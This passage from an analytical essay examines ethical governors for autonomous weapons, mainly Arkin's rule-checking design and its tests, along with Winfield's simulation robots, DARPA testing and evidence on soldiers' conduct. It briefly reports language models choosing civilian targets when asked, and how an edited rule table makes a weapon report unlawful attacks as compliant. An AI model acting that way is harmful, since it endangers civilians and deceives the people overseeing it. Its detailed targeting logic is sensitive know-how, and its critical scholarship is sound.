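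Restricting the setting can therefore remove the *machine's* need for ethical reasoning, but only where its owners can be confident about who is there. People still have to make the ethical decisions about where the boundary goes and how much doubt is acceptable inside it. Robbins himself says that envelopment doesn't settle which functions, such as killing someone, people should give to machines. He also points out that people understand and control guns very well, yet guns still kill too many people in the United States.

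### Refusing immoral orders

An ethical machine might refuse to let people misuse it. One participant in the 2025 study *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* wanted robots to have enough morality to stop anyone from using them to harm others, but added that it is difficult to say what is right and wrong.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the same difficulty their main objection. They imagine a woman who has been drinking with her partner and then has to flee his violence, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. It isn't obvious whether driving away would be a misuse of the car. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without any ethics won't start, and so is hardly better than one that can at least consider her reasons.

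The objection is weaker in war, where some misuse is easy to recognise. The law clearly forbids shooting prisoners, and Formosa and Ryan note broad, though not universal, agreement on the rules of war. A gun that would not fire at people who had surrendered might stop an angry soldier from committing a crime.

It would be much less likely to stop the soldier's government. An army that means to attack civilians can buy weapons without this feature or remove it. Winfield and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, so anyone with access to them could reverse its behaviour. Winfield argues that this makes ethical robots unusually vulnerable to hackers, and an enemy at war would have a strong reason to hack them.

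Refusal also makes a weapon less predictable. Formosa and Ryan, drawing on work by Heather Roff and David Danks, compare an ordinary bomb, which explodes unless it malfunctions, with an autonomous weapon that might not explode if it detects a child. Most people would prefer the second weapon near a school, but a commander whose troops are about to cross open ground needs to know whether it will work. A weapon with a few published rules for refusing would be easier to plan around than one that decided case by case.

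The remaining argument is a modest one for weapons that can refuse clearly criminal orders from individual soldiers. Even these weapons may not need ethical reasoning. If a gun can recognise surrender, its engineers can make the trigger lock whenever someone surrenders. An ethical theory would not help a gun that lacks this ability.

### An exception for weapons

Formosa and Ryan are more cautious about weapons than their test might suggest, and they do not go as far as arguing for ethical weapons. They say that worries about military robots are a reason either to ban robots designed to kill people or to think very carefully before using them. They also say that we may want to keep a person in the loop for such weapons, unlike for driverless cars. The last part of their test, which is whether handing the judgement to a person is both possible and suitable, leaves room for this.

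Several other supporters of machine ethics are just as careful. Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, don't want machines to act on their own wherever people disagree about the right behaviour. Poulsen would make every machine safe first and let it make ethical decisions only within its safety limits. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if the user is about to hit someone. In a weapon built this way, the ethical program could cancel an attack but could not authorise one that the fixed limits forbade.

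More recent work has not settled the dispute. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten recent papers and found that one openly favoured developing artificial moral agents (Formosa and Ryan's), two clearly opposed it, and seven were neutral. They suggest that such agents may work best as tools that assist people's ethical judgement. Such a tool could help the crew of a warship, but on a drone that has lost contact with its operators it would have no one to assist.

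Some writers on weapons instead look for ways to have people make the judgement beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which record what people have decided before a mission so that they can be responsible for what the weapon does later. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users want, from "will-offloading" ones, and argues that an unsupervised weapon can still be under meaningful human control if it is will-extending. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, likewise argues that people can control AI weapons in various ways, and that useful policies will require classifying those ways carefully.

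If a commander has already decided what should happen, the weapon only has to carry out the decision reliably, and safe design may well be enough. But commanders cannot decide about something they never considered. A commander who ordered an attack on a fuel truck may have had no view about a minibus beside it. An advance directive can cover this case with a general instruction, such as to abandon the attack if civilians appear, but then it has the same drawbacks as any other fixed rule.

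Other researchers are trying to build machines that could do better. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes agents that act on moral reasons, which can include an order of priority for when obligations conflict, but it notes that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to build in. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) describes current approaches as lacking the necessary moral robustness, and it puts into formal logic Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, proposes a design based on virtues and discusses problems with using ethical theories to design machines. The failings of safe design are a reason to add ethical reasoning only if that reasoning would do better. On a supply road, a crude rule that wastes half the drones may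 still be preferable to a subtler program that sometimes attacks the minibus.

A person would also need a way to challenge the program's judgement. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, lists grounds for a challenge, such as the machine having false information or being unable to explain its choice. The most important requirement on the list is that people can intervene and override the machine, because a human decision should take precedence. But Aijaz concedes that an immediate challenge isn't always possible in warfare. Overriding a drone requires a working link, so the machine in the table with the strongest case for ethical reasoning is also one that nobody could correct in flight. Its owners would have to find the program's mistakes before launch, in tests that included minibuses as well as trucks.

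## Building the laws of war into an armed robot

The fourth premise is that engineers can build machines that apply ethical considerations at least as well as soldiers do. The best-documented attempt is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which the US Army paid for as part of a three-year project. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the project as creating an artificial "conscience" for robots that might act more humanely than people under stress. Arkin built the prototype with two of his students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and it controlled a simulated aircraft.

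### How the governor works

Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the weapons that would carry them out. He took the name from the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe bounds. In the tests, the software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, express the requirement in terms of sets. *P* is the set of everything the robot could do in a given situation, and *U* is the subset of *P* containing the uses of lethal force that would break a rule. The robot must never carry out an action in *U*. If its software generates one, the governor replaces it with an acceptable action or with no action.

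Each time the software proposes an action, the governor works out whether the action belongs to *U*. It converts the proposed action, the robot's sensor data, mission details and reports from other military sources into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders allow attacks) or "the target is near a hospital". The statement "the target is discriminated" is true if the software's certainty that the target is an enemy reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.

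It then compares the statements with two sets of coded rules: prohibitions, which forbid certain attacks, and obligations, which require certain attacks. Prohibitions taken from the laws of war stay the same from one mission to the next, and changing one requires special permission from two people. Obligations come from each mission's rules of engagement. Each rule has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical formula for the computer. For example, one prohibition applies whenever the target is discriminated and is near a cultural landmark.

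The governor applies the rules in a fixed order:

1. It considers an attack only while commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. If the target isn't discriminated, the robot holds its fire. It may try to get a better view.
3. If any prohibition applies, the robot holds its fire and reports which one. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly troops to take a prisoner.
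4. If no obligation applies, the robot holds its fire.
5. If no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, the governor looks for a way to attack that does acceptable harm to civilians. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

The fourth step restricts the robot more than the law requires. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy army's cook without specific orders, but the robot may do so only if its orders cover such targets. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that "permissibility alone is inadequate", partly because an explicit obligation makes it easier to establish who is responsible for an attack.

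The robot does not fire if any check fails. This is a sensible default for an aircraft hunting convoys, but it would be less so for a robot protecting a village, where holding fire could also get civilians killed.

### Choosing a weapon

In the fifth step, the governor searches for a weapon and a point from which to release it. Arkin's team gave it invented figures for each weapon, including these for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

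| Weapon | Chance of stopping the convoy | Civilians at risk within | Buildings at risk within |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 6 inches |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It finds every release point from which that weapon could destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital. For each remaining point, it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, and it selects the point that would cause the least harm. It then checks whether that harm is too great for the importance of the target. If so, it tries the next most effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

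A table determines how much harm is too much. "Military necessity" here means the importance of the target, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and "collateral damage" means harm to civilians and their property.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
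| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

These values were hypothetical too, and the table does not define "low" or "high" as a number of deaths. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits, so a commander who raised a target from 3 to 4 would change nothing. Level 5 has no upper limit, so only the prohibitions could stop an attack that would kill hundreds of people. The legal rule of proportionality makes no such exception for very important targets.

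Military officers already receive limits set in advance, though. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the Non-combatant Casualty Value, an American military measure that sets thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. Arkin's table gives a machine the same kind of instruction.

### The funeral

In both published tests, an unmanned aircraft followed a set route over two kill zones, looking for enemy soldiers and vehicles. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs. Arkin's team set military necessity at 2 because no important targets were known to be in the area.

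In the first test, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a kill zone, and its software proposed attacking them. The governor established that the soldiers were a discriminated target. It also established that they were near a cultural landmark, because Arkin's team had classed the cemetery as one, so the prohibition applied. The governor blocked the attack before it evaluated any weapon, and reported the reason.

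Arkin and his colleagues based this test loosely on a real event. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's output matched the human decision, but the rule it applied had been written with that decision in mind.

The rule is also cruder than the law. A protected monument can lose its protection if soldiers use it for fighting. If the enemy had set up a rocket launcher among the graves, the rule as written would still have blocked the attack. A programmer could add an exception, but would then have to define "using it for fighting" in terms the sensors could detect, and that definition might or might not cover armed mourners.

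### The convoy and the taxi

In the second test, the aircraft found an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. A hospital stood a short distance to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and one obligation required the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor therefore began its search with the guided bomb.

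Some release points for the bomb would have damaged the hospital, which was prohibited. Others would have damaged the flats and killed more civilians than the table allows at level 2. The governor eventually found a point that spared both buildings, but the taxi was still inside the area where civilians might die. No release point would have removed all risk to civilians. The attack went ahead because the expected harm counted as low, which the table permits at level 2.

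If someone had rated the convoy's importance 1 instead of 2, the table would have ruled out that strike, even though the convoy, the taxi and its possible passengers would have been the same. Whoever filled in the table and whoever rated the convoy therefore did the moral weighing. The governor solved the hard geometrical problem of finding the release point and looked up whether the remaining deaths were acceptable.

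At level 1, the governor might still have attacked the convoy. It would have moved on to the Hellfire, which endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so the taxi would almost certainly have been safe. One Hellfire has only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, but all four together would have had about a 59% chance if the shots were independent (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59).

That option was also available at level 2, but the governor did not evaluate it, because it stops at the first weapon whose least harmful use is within the limit. It chose the least harmful release point for the bomb without checking whether another weapon would do less harm. This fits poorly with the principle that Arkin's team meant to follow, the philosopher Michael Walzer's "double intention". Walzer held that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not just tolerate them as a side effect, and must make sacrifices to do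 so. Giving up some chance of destroying an unimportant convoy to save a taxi driver seems to be such a sacrifice. Programmers could fix this by making the governor compare all the weapons, but they would then have to decide how much military success a civilian life is worth.

### The missing eyes

The simulator identified the enemy vehicles for the governor and gave it the hospital's location. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed accurate target recognition, which they described as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to eventually recognize targets better than people, because machines can combine more sensors and sources of information.

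Software has since become much better at recognising vehicles. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, can apparently pick out particular kinds of truck. But the governor must also determine whom a tanker's fuel is for, and whether a man lying beside the road is wounded or taking aim. *Warfare* notes that people still disagree about whether machines can now, or ever will, understand context well enough to meet the legal requirements.

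The governor does not correct mistakes made at this stage. If the software labels a school bus an enemy lorry, the robot could kill the children on board even if every later step works perfectly. A higher certainty threshold would prevent some of these deaths, but only if the software's certainty reliably indicates how often it is right.

The two tests therefore show that engineers can code some laws of war and make a machine obey them when it perceives its surroundings correctly. They don't show that the machine would obey those laws in a real war, where it would have to identify what its sensors detect.

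### Signing for the mission

Arkin's full design has three other parts. According to *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's summary of Arkin's 2009 book, one of them would stop the robot's software from proposing unlawful attacks, so the governor would only be a second check. The other two are the responsibility advisor and the ethical adaptor.

The responsibility advisor is a series of screens that an operator must complete before a mission. The operator logs in, and the system checks when he was trained. He then selects a mission, reads its obligations one at a time and ticks a box for each. The system also shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training, and he types his name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules and to those who translate them into code.

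In the only test described, an experimenter posed as a new user, and the system displayed the right rules. This doesn't show that operators would understand the rules or act differently because of them. An officer who has ticked the same boxes before thirty missions may well stop reading them.

The operator can also override the governor. It takes two people to make the robot fire when the governor forbids it, but only one to stop an attack. The system reports any override to fire to military lawyers and international authorities. In a survey Arkin ran for the same project, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical. The override to fire means the robot's refusal is not final, and Arkin and colleagues suggest it might be wiser to leave it out.

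The published logic for overrides has a more basic problem, because an override reverses whatever answer the governor gives. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted attack because something looks wrong, and a bus then pulls up beside the target. The governor now forbids the attack, but the override, if still in force, reverses that answer and permits it. Requiring two people to authorise an attack would prevent this only if the software detected that the old override now permitted the attack instead of stopping it. Separating the controls for stopping and permitting an attack would be a safer design, and it is a matter of ordinary engineering rather than ethics.

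### A variable called guilt

The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from a robot that has done more damage than it predicted. After each attack, the robot estimates the actual harm. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds points to a running total that Arkin's team call "guilt", though they say the robot feels nothing. Criticism from an operator can also add points. As the total rises, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The total can't fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes.

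In the demonstration, each civilian casualty counted 1 point. Each step by which civilian casualties exceeded what the target's importance allowed counted 50, and each such step for damage to buildings counted 25. The designers then multiplied the sum by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. An unmanned helicopter dropped a guided bomb, having predicted no civilian harm, but two civilians died and a building was badly damaged. The adaptor calculated:

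0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked again with Hellfires and again killed more civilians than predicted, which brought the total to the maximum of 100 and disabled all its weapons. It could still have flown reconnaissance.

IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that such a system acts only after an atrocity. That is true, but the system can still prevent further harm, just as a fuse that blows after a fault can still prevent a fire. A robot whose forecasts have failed twice shouldn't make a third attack, and Arkin and colleagues reasonably argue that this mechanism is better than none.

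A worse flaw is that, unless an operator complains, the adaptor counts only harm that exceeds the forecast. The deaths of the taxi passengers in the convoy test would have added nothing to the total if the governor had predicted them correctly. A robot could kill a few civilians on every mission, always within the permitted limit, and keep all its weapons. Even unexpected deaths count for less on more important missions. The multiplier for a mission of high importance is 0.5, so the first attack would have added only 38.5 points. The designers acknowledge that they chose all of these numbers arbitrarily.

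### Ethical reasoning or checking rules

The governor meets Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent in a limited way. Unlike a ship's gun with firing cut-outs, it contains a statement that cultural property deserves protection, blocks an attack because of that statement, can report the reason, and compares harm to civilians with the importance of a target.

But when principles conflict, the governor can only apply a resolution someone has already entered, which is less than Moor had in mind. In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) use Arkin's design as their example of keeping a machine's behaviour within permissible limits, which they distinguish from real moral autonomy. Arkin set a modest standard in an interview with Robohub, where he defined an ethical robot as one that can comply with people's ethical and social norms, including the law.

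Suppose a commander has rated fuel trucks 2 and rocket launchers 5. If a drone without a communications link finds a launcher about to fire on a town, the governor will allow more harm to bystanders than it would for a truck. A single fixed limit would allow the same harm for both. But the governor will also allow just as much harm for a launcher that has broken down, because the rating applies to the type of vehicle. A programmer who thought of this case could add a rule for it, but the governor cannot detect that a rule is missing.

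Lawyers have questioned whether the rules can be coded at all. In a comment included in Park's summary, Philip Alston considers the idea that the laws of war can be reduced to "programmable formulae" far more problematic than Arkin suggests. Sarah Knuckey adds that lawyers have argued heatedly over the meaning of core concepts such as distinction and direct participation in hostilities. They might disagree, for example, about whether a civilian who drives ammunition to an army depot is participating directly. An army could tell its programmers to adopt one reading, as it already tells its soldiers, and this would at least make its position public and consistent. Proportionality is harder to code because the law provides no formula for it. Arkin used the necessity table as a substitute.

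The governor therefore seems to qualify as an explicit ethical agent, though a very simple one. It follows ethical rules and does a little arithmetic with ethical values, but it doesn't derive the rules or values itself. It is doubtful that the Pentagon ever meant to use it. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was not clear when the Pentagon would do so, "if ever".

### Winfield's rescuing robots

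Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol took a different approach, in which a robot simulates each action available to it and compares the outcomes. They tested it on real robots, so small errors of movement and timing could affect the results.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a robot crossing a floor with a "hole" marked on it. A second robot, standing in for a person, headed straight for the hole without detecting it. The first robot was to continue on its way if the person would be equally safe whatever it did, and otherwise to choose the action with the least unsafe outcome for the person. It moved into the second robot's path and made that robot turn aside, succeeding every time.

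The team then added a second "person" for the robot to rescue. In 33 runs it saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it clearly had time to save at least one in each run. Winfield found that it sometimes "dithers": it started towards one, detected the other, turned, and reached neither in time.

The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thought that ethicists, not engineers, should decide on one. But telling the robot to finish whichever rescue it had started would probably have saved more, and that instruction requires no ethical theory. Arkin's tests, in which a simulated aircraft finds a convoy in a known place, are unlikely to reveal a fault like this failure to stick to a choice.

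In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst contrast internal simulation with designs that check logical statements. Simulation can find a solution that no programmer wrote down, such as getting in someone's way to save them. But people still have to specify which outcomes are bad. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which uses formal methods to check a model of such a robot, acknowledges that its ethical priorities must be "externally decided". Arkin's governor also relies on people to make these decisions.

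In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield classes his robot as an explicit ethical agent because it evaluates consequences before acting. But he agrees that it is limited and calls it an "ethical zombie", since it has to follow its coded rules and can't justify its actions.

### One line of code

A small code change can make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested the change with two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall. One played a person who had to choose between two spots on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other, the helper, had the answer and could point to a spot, walk to one, or do nothing.

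The helper simulated each option and scored the result for the person and for itself, with a higher score for ending up further from the wrong spot. Call these scores *h* and *r*. The researchers then changed only the value that the helper tried to maximise:

- To make it ethical, they used *h*. When the person headed for the wrong spot, the helper waved and pointed to the right one.
- To make it competitive, they used *r*. The helper went to the right spot itself and ignored the person.
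- To make it aggressive, they used −*h*. When the person headed for the right spot, the helper pointed to the wrong one.

The rest of the program stayed the same. The aggressive robot relied on all the earlier work on predicting what a person would do and how they would respond to advice.

An armed version would be at least as easy to alter. Someone with access to Arkin's governor could change "forbidden" to "permitted" in a few cells of the table, and the machine would then report that its attacks complied with the rules.

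Vanderelst and Winfield consider making a robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if they don't match. They doubt this would stop determined designers or hackers. An enemy could also disable a drone that relied on the check by jamming its link to the server, while a drone that kept working without the check would lose the protection when it was most needed. They conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse by itself and that laws are also needed.

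### Measuring a weapon's ethics

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since funded work on how to test such a machine. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals in January of that year, and the agency later awarded seven contracts. The name honours the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose stories are often about robots that obey simple ethical laws with bad results. The programme is meant to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would handle it. It does not build weapons or write their software.

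Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, says the programme runs for 24 months and compares the measurements it is meant to produce to "technology readiness levels", a widely used scale for the maturity of equipment. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when DARPA (2024) announced the contracts.

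In one of the projects, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues work with engineers at Lockheed Martin, one of the seven contractors. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes their proposal to give weapons a score. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark abilities the law doesn't require, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm. A weapon rated 1A would therefore be lawful and follow Walzer's principle.

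The score depends on the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's design, and how the weapon behaves in many simulated variations of one situation. The example is again the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi. Testing variations would be a clear advance on the 2009 test. Testers could fill the taxi, move it, or replace it with a minibus to see whether a small change made the weapon do something terrible.

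The testers still need to know the right answer in each variation. They can take it from the law for the hospital, but somebody has to decide whether a taxi passenger's life outweighs the chance to destroy an unimportant convoy, and the score will then measure how closely the weapon agrees with that person. A numerical score could also hide serious disagreements. If a military lawyer accepted both choices, a weapon that would risk the taxi and one that would let the convoy go might both score 1.

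### Recent governors

Engineers have continued to develop governors, but mostly for civilian robots. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes one for robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of risk with a check against coded rules. This might suit a weapon better than Arkin's true-or-false statements, since the system would not have to convert "probably near a school" into yes or no. But a robot arm can usually stop and wait for help when the risk looks high, while a drone without a communications link can't get help from an operator.

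*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises earlier governors for judging single actions or short plans. It proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time, with a running measure called "mechanical guilt" that tracks how far the behaviour departs from what is acceptable. Arkin's adaptor already kept a running total, but only of harm that exceeded the forecast. If mechanical guilt also counted the deaths permitted in each attack, it could detect a robot that kills a few civilians on every mission.

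*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that researchers have concentrated on collecting and verifying social, legal and ethical rules, and have largely neglected implementing and testing them. It proposes steering a running system away from states that would break the rules. Other researchers test general-purpose language models in military roles instead of coding rules. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that models asked to pick targets usually complied and often chose civilians.

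*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture for keeping autonomous weapons under the law, and notes that a military system may have to operate alongside those of allied forces. Arkin's tests involved a single aircraft with a single table. Two allies might well rate the same convoy differently, or be bound by different treaties. One ally's drone could then block the attack to protect the taxi while the other's carried it out, with both governors working as their programmers intended.

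## Whether machines would judge better than soldiers

The fourth premise also requires a machine to apply ethical rules at least as well as the soldier it replaces. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is "convinced" that robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to be perfect. That is a sensible standard, since a robot that kills some civilians is still an improvement if soldiers would have killed more. To show that robots meet it, he needs evidence about both robots and soldiers, but nearly all of his evidence is about soldiers.

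### Arkin's case

The strongest of his six reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until the car arrives, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) adds that robots could find out whether someone is hostile by taking risks no commander would ask people to take.

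Robots lack the fear, anger and desire for revenge that lead to war crimes. They need not repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who interpreted new information to fit what they already expected. They could carry better sensors and combine reports from more sources in less time. A robot working alongside soldiers could record what everyone did and report abuses, and its presence alone might deter some.

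Several of these benefits do not require the robot to choose its own targets. A soldier who operates a robot from a bunker is not in danger either, and can also let the car come closer. An autonomous robot should therefore often be compared with a calm operator watching a video link, who is harder to outperform than a frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint. Arkin reasonably worries that distance makes killing too easy for operators, but software has no reluctance to kill in the first place. Reporting abuses requires a camera but not an armed robot.

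Arkin also lists a dozen kinds of thinking that get civilians killed and calls them alien to artificial intelligence. That is probably true of revenge and recklessness. But the list also includes punishing a population to make it obey and killing people who might take up arms later. Those are often policies, and an army that adopts one can program its robots to carry it out.

Emotions can also hold soldiers back. Arkin cites a Second World War study of 400 American soldiers in which only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed this finding. If the figures are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a robot would not share that reluctance.

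### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin's evidence of how soldiers behave comes mainly from a US Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Its main subject was mental health, but for the first time it included questions about ethics. Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq filled in anonymous questionnaires. According to *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007), officials had picked the units that had seen the most combat.

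About 10% admitted mistreating civilians, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. The table gives some of the other answers. The figures on torture come from the Sun Journal and the rest from Arkin's list.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
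| Would allow torture to get important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for damaging property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent of the troops surveyed thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, and losing a team member was linked to more violations.

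Published figures from the survey differ. Arkin's list implies that 55% of soldiers would report the killing of an innocent person, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the figure at 44%. The 44% includes only those who agreed or strongly agreed, so the rest probably include some who were undecided. On either figure, the army could not rely on soldiers to report one another.

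The survey shows that many soldiers under heavy strain held attitudes that put civilians at risk, and that a sizeable minority acted on them. Arkin is right to take this seriously. But the published questions are about insults, kicks, broken property and opinions, and a robot that never kicked a civilian could still shoot the wrong people. The questions don't cover how often soldiers shot someone they should not have shot, which an army would need to know before replacing them with armed robots.

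It is also unclear how far emotion caused the misconduct. In *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Department of Defense told Congress that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to ethical violations. The department thought it more likely that some troops later felt guilty or depressed about things they had done in combat. It had an interest in defending its troops, but Warner and colleagues also found that post-traumatic stress did not predict misconduct once they allowed for how much combat a soldier had seen. Intense combat was the strongest predictor. A robot might still do better in intense combat because it would not be angry, but it would have to identify people in smoke and confusion.

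The most awkward finding for Arkin is that soldiers can improve. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers whose officers gave them one 60-to-90-minute training session built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of those surveyed said they had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5.0% of a new random sample said they had. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

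There was no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had just heard the right answers from their own officers may have repeated them on the form. The fighting in much of Iraq had also eased in the meantime. But even if only half the improvement was real, an afternoon of film clips did much to fix the failing that Arkin wants robots to fix, so a robot would have to judge better than soldiers who had received such training.

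The soldiers' worst results in the survey also come from conditions in which Arkin himself would not use the robots. By 2014 he wanted to limit armed robots to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a border zone, in wars between states and "not counterinsurgency". He wanted them to work alongside soldiers in places where they would rarely meet civilians. The soldiers surveyed in Iraq in 2006 were fighting a counterinsurgency among many civilians.

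### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, is Arkin's best-known critic. He argues in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that robots cannot distinguish combatants from non-combatants or ensure that an attack is proportionate.

On distinction, or telling civilians from combatants, Sharkey (2012) argues that sensors may establish that something is a human being but little else. An article from SGR (2019), a British scientists' group, gives the example of a child in a war zone who holds out her ice cream to share it with a robot, which mistakes the ice cream for a weapon and shoots her. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a soldier tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding what the person intends.

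Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and angle that will do the least damage around a target, and he grants that computers may do this well. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. Arkin's ethical governor relied on the people who filled in its table to make that decision.

Arkin replies that soldiers also make these mistakes. Some have shot children holding toys. If a robot shot fewer, the ice cream example would not be a reason to prefer soldiers. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, and it shifts the question from whether robots can make the distinction, which Sharkey says they cannot, to whether they would err less often than soldiers. But it doesn't show that they would. In 2014 Arkin himself listed fully automated recognition of combatants and non-combatants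 as an open research question, along with recognising that a lawful target has since surrendered or been wounded.

Arkin cites a transcript of an American helicopter attack in which the pilot reported that a man beside a destroyed truck was wounded. A commander replied, "Hit him," and the crew killed the man. Arkin's governor has a rule against shooting the wounded, so it should have blocked that shot, but only if something had told it that the man was wounded. Although the pilot knew this and fired anyway, a robot might not have recognised it at all.

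### Recognising protected people

Even software that recognises vehicles and human figures well still has to establish what someone is doing and whether the law protects them.

Software that tracks a person's limbs can detect arms raised in surrender, as the SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly could almost twenty years ago. But people also surrender by dropping a rifle, waving a shirt or lying still, and someone lying still may be a sniper. When Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robots in 2025, human operators were controlling the robots.

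DARPA's Triage Challenge, which held its second contest in 2025, has teams send drones and ground robots into mock disasters to find casualties and report signs of injury such as heavy bleeding. This is useful, but a man with a bleeding leg who is still aiming a rifle remains a lawful target, and software that detected only the blood would spare him. The software would also have to recognize how an injured man is using his rifle, or it might kill someone who is leaning on it as a crutch.

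*Civilian status.* As on Ukraine's supply roads, nothing visible may distinguish a civilian driver from a military one.

Performance also drops when conditions differ from those in training. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that human analysts in an American corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, against about 60% for Project Maven's software, which could fall to around 30% in snow. Tanks are also much easier to classify than a farmer with a shovel. The software has had more than two years to improve since that report, but the figures still matter because they compare people and a machine at the same task, which almost none of the other evidence does.

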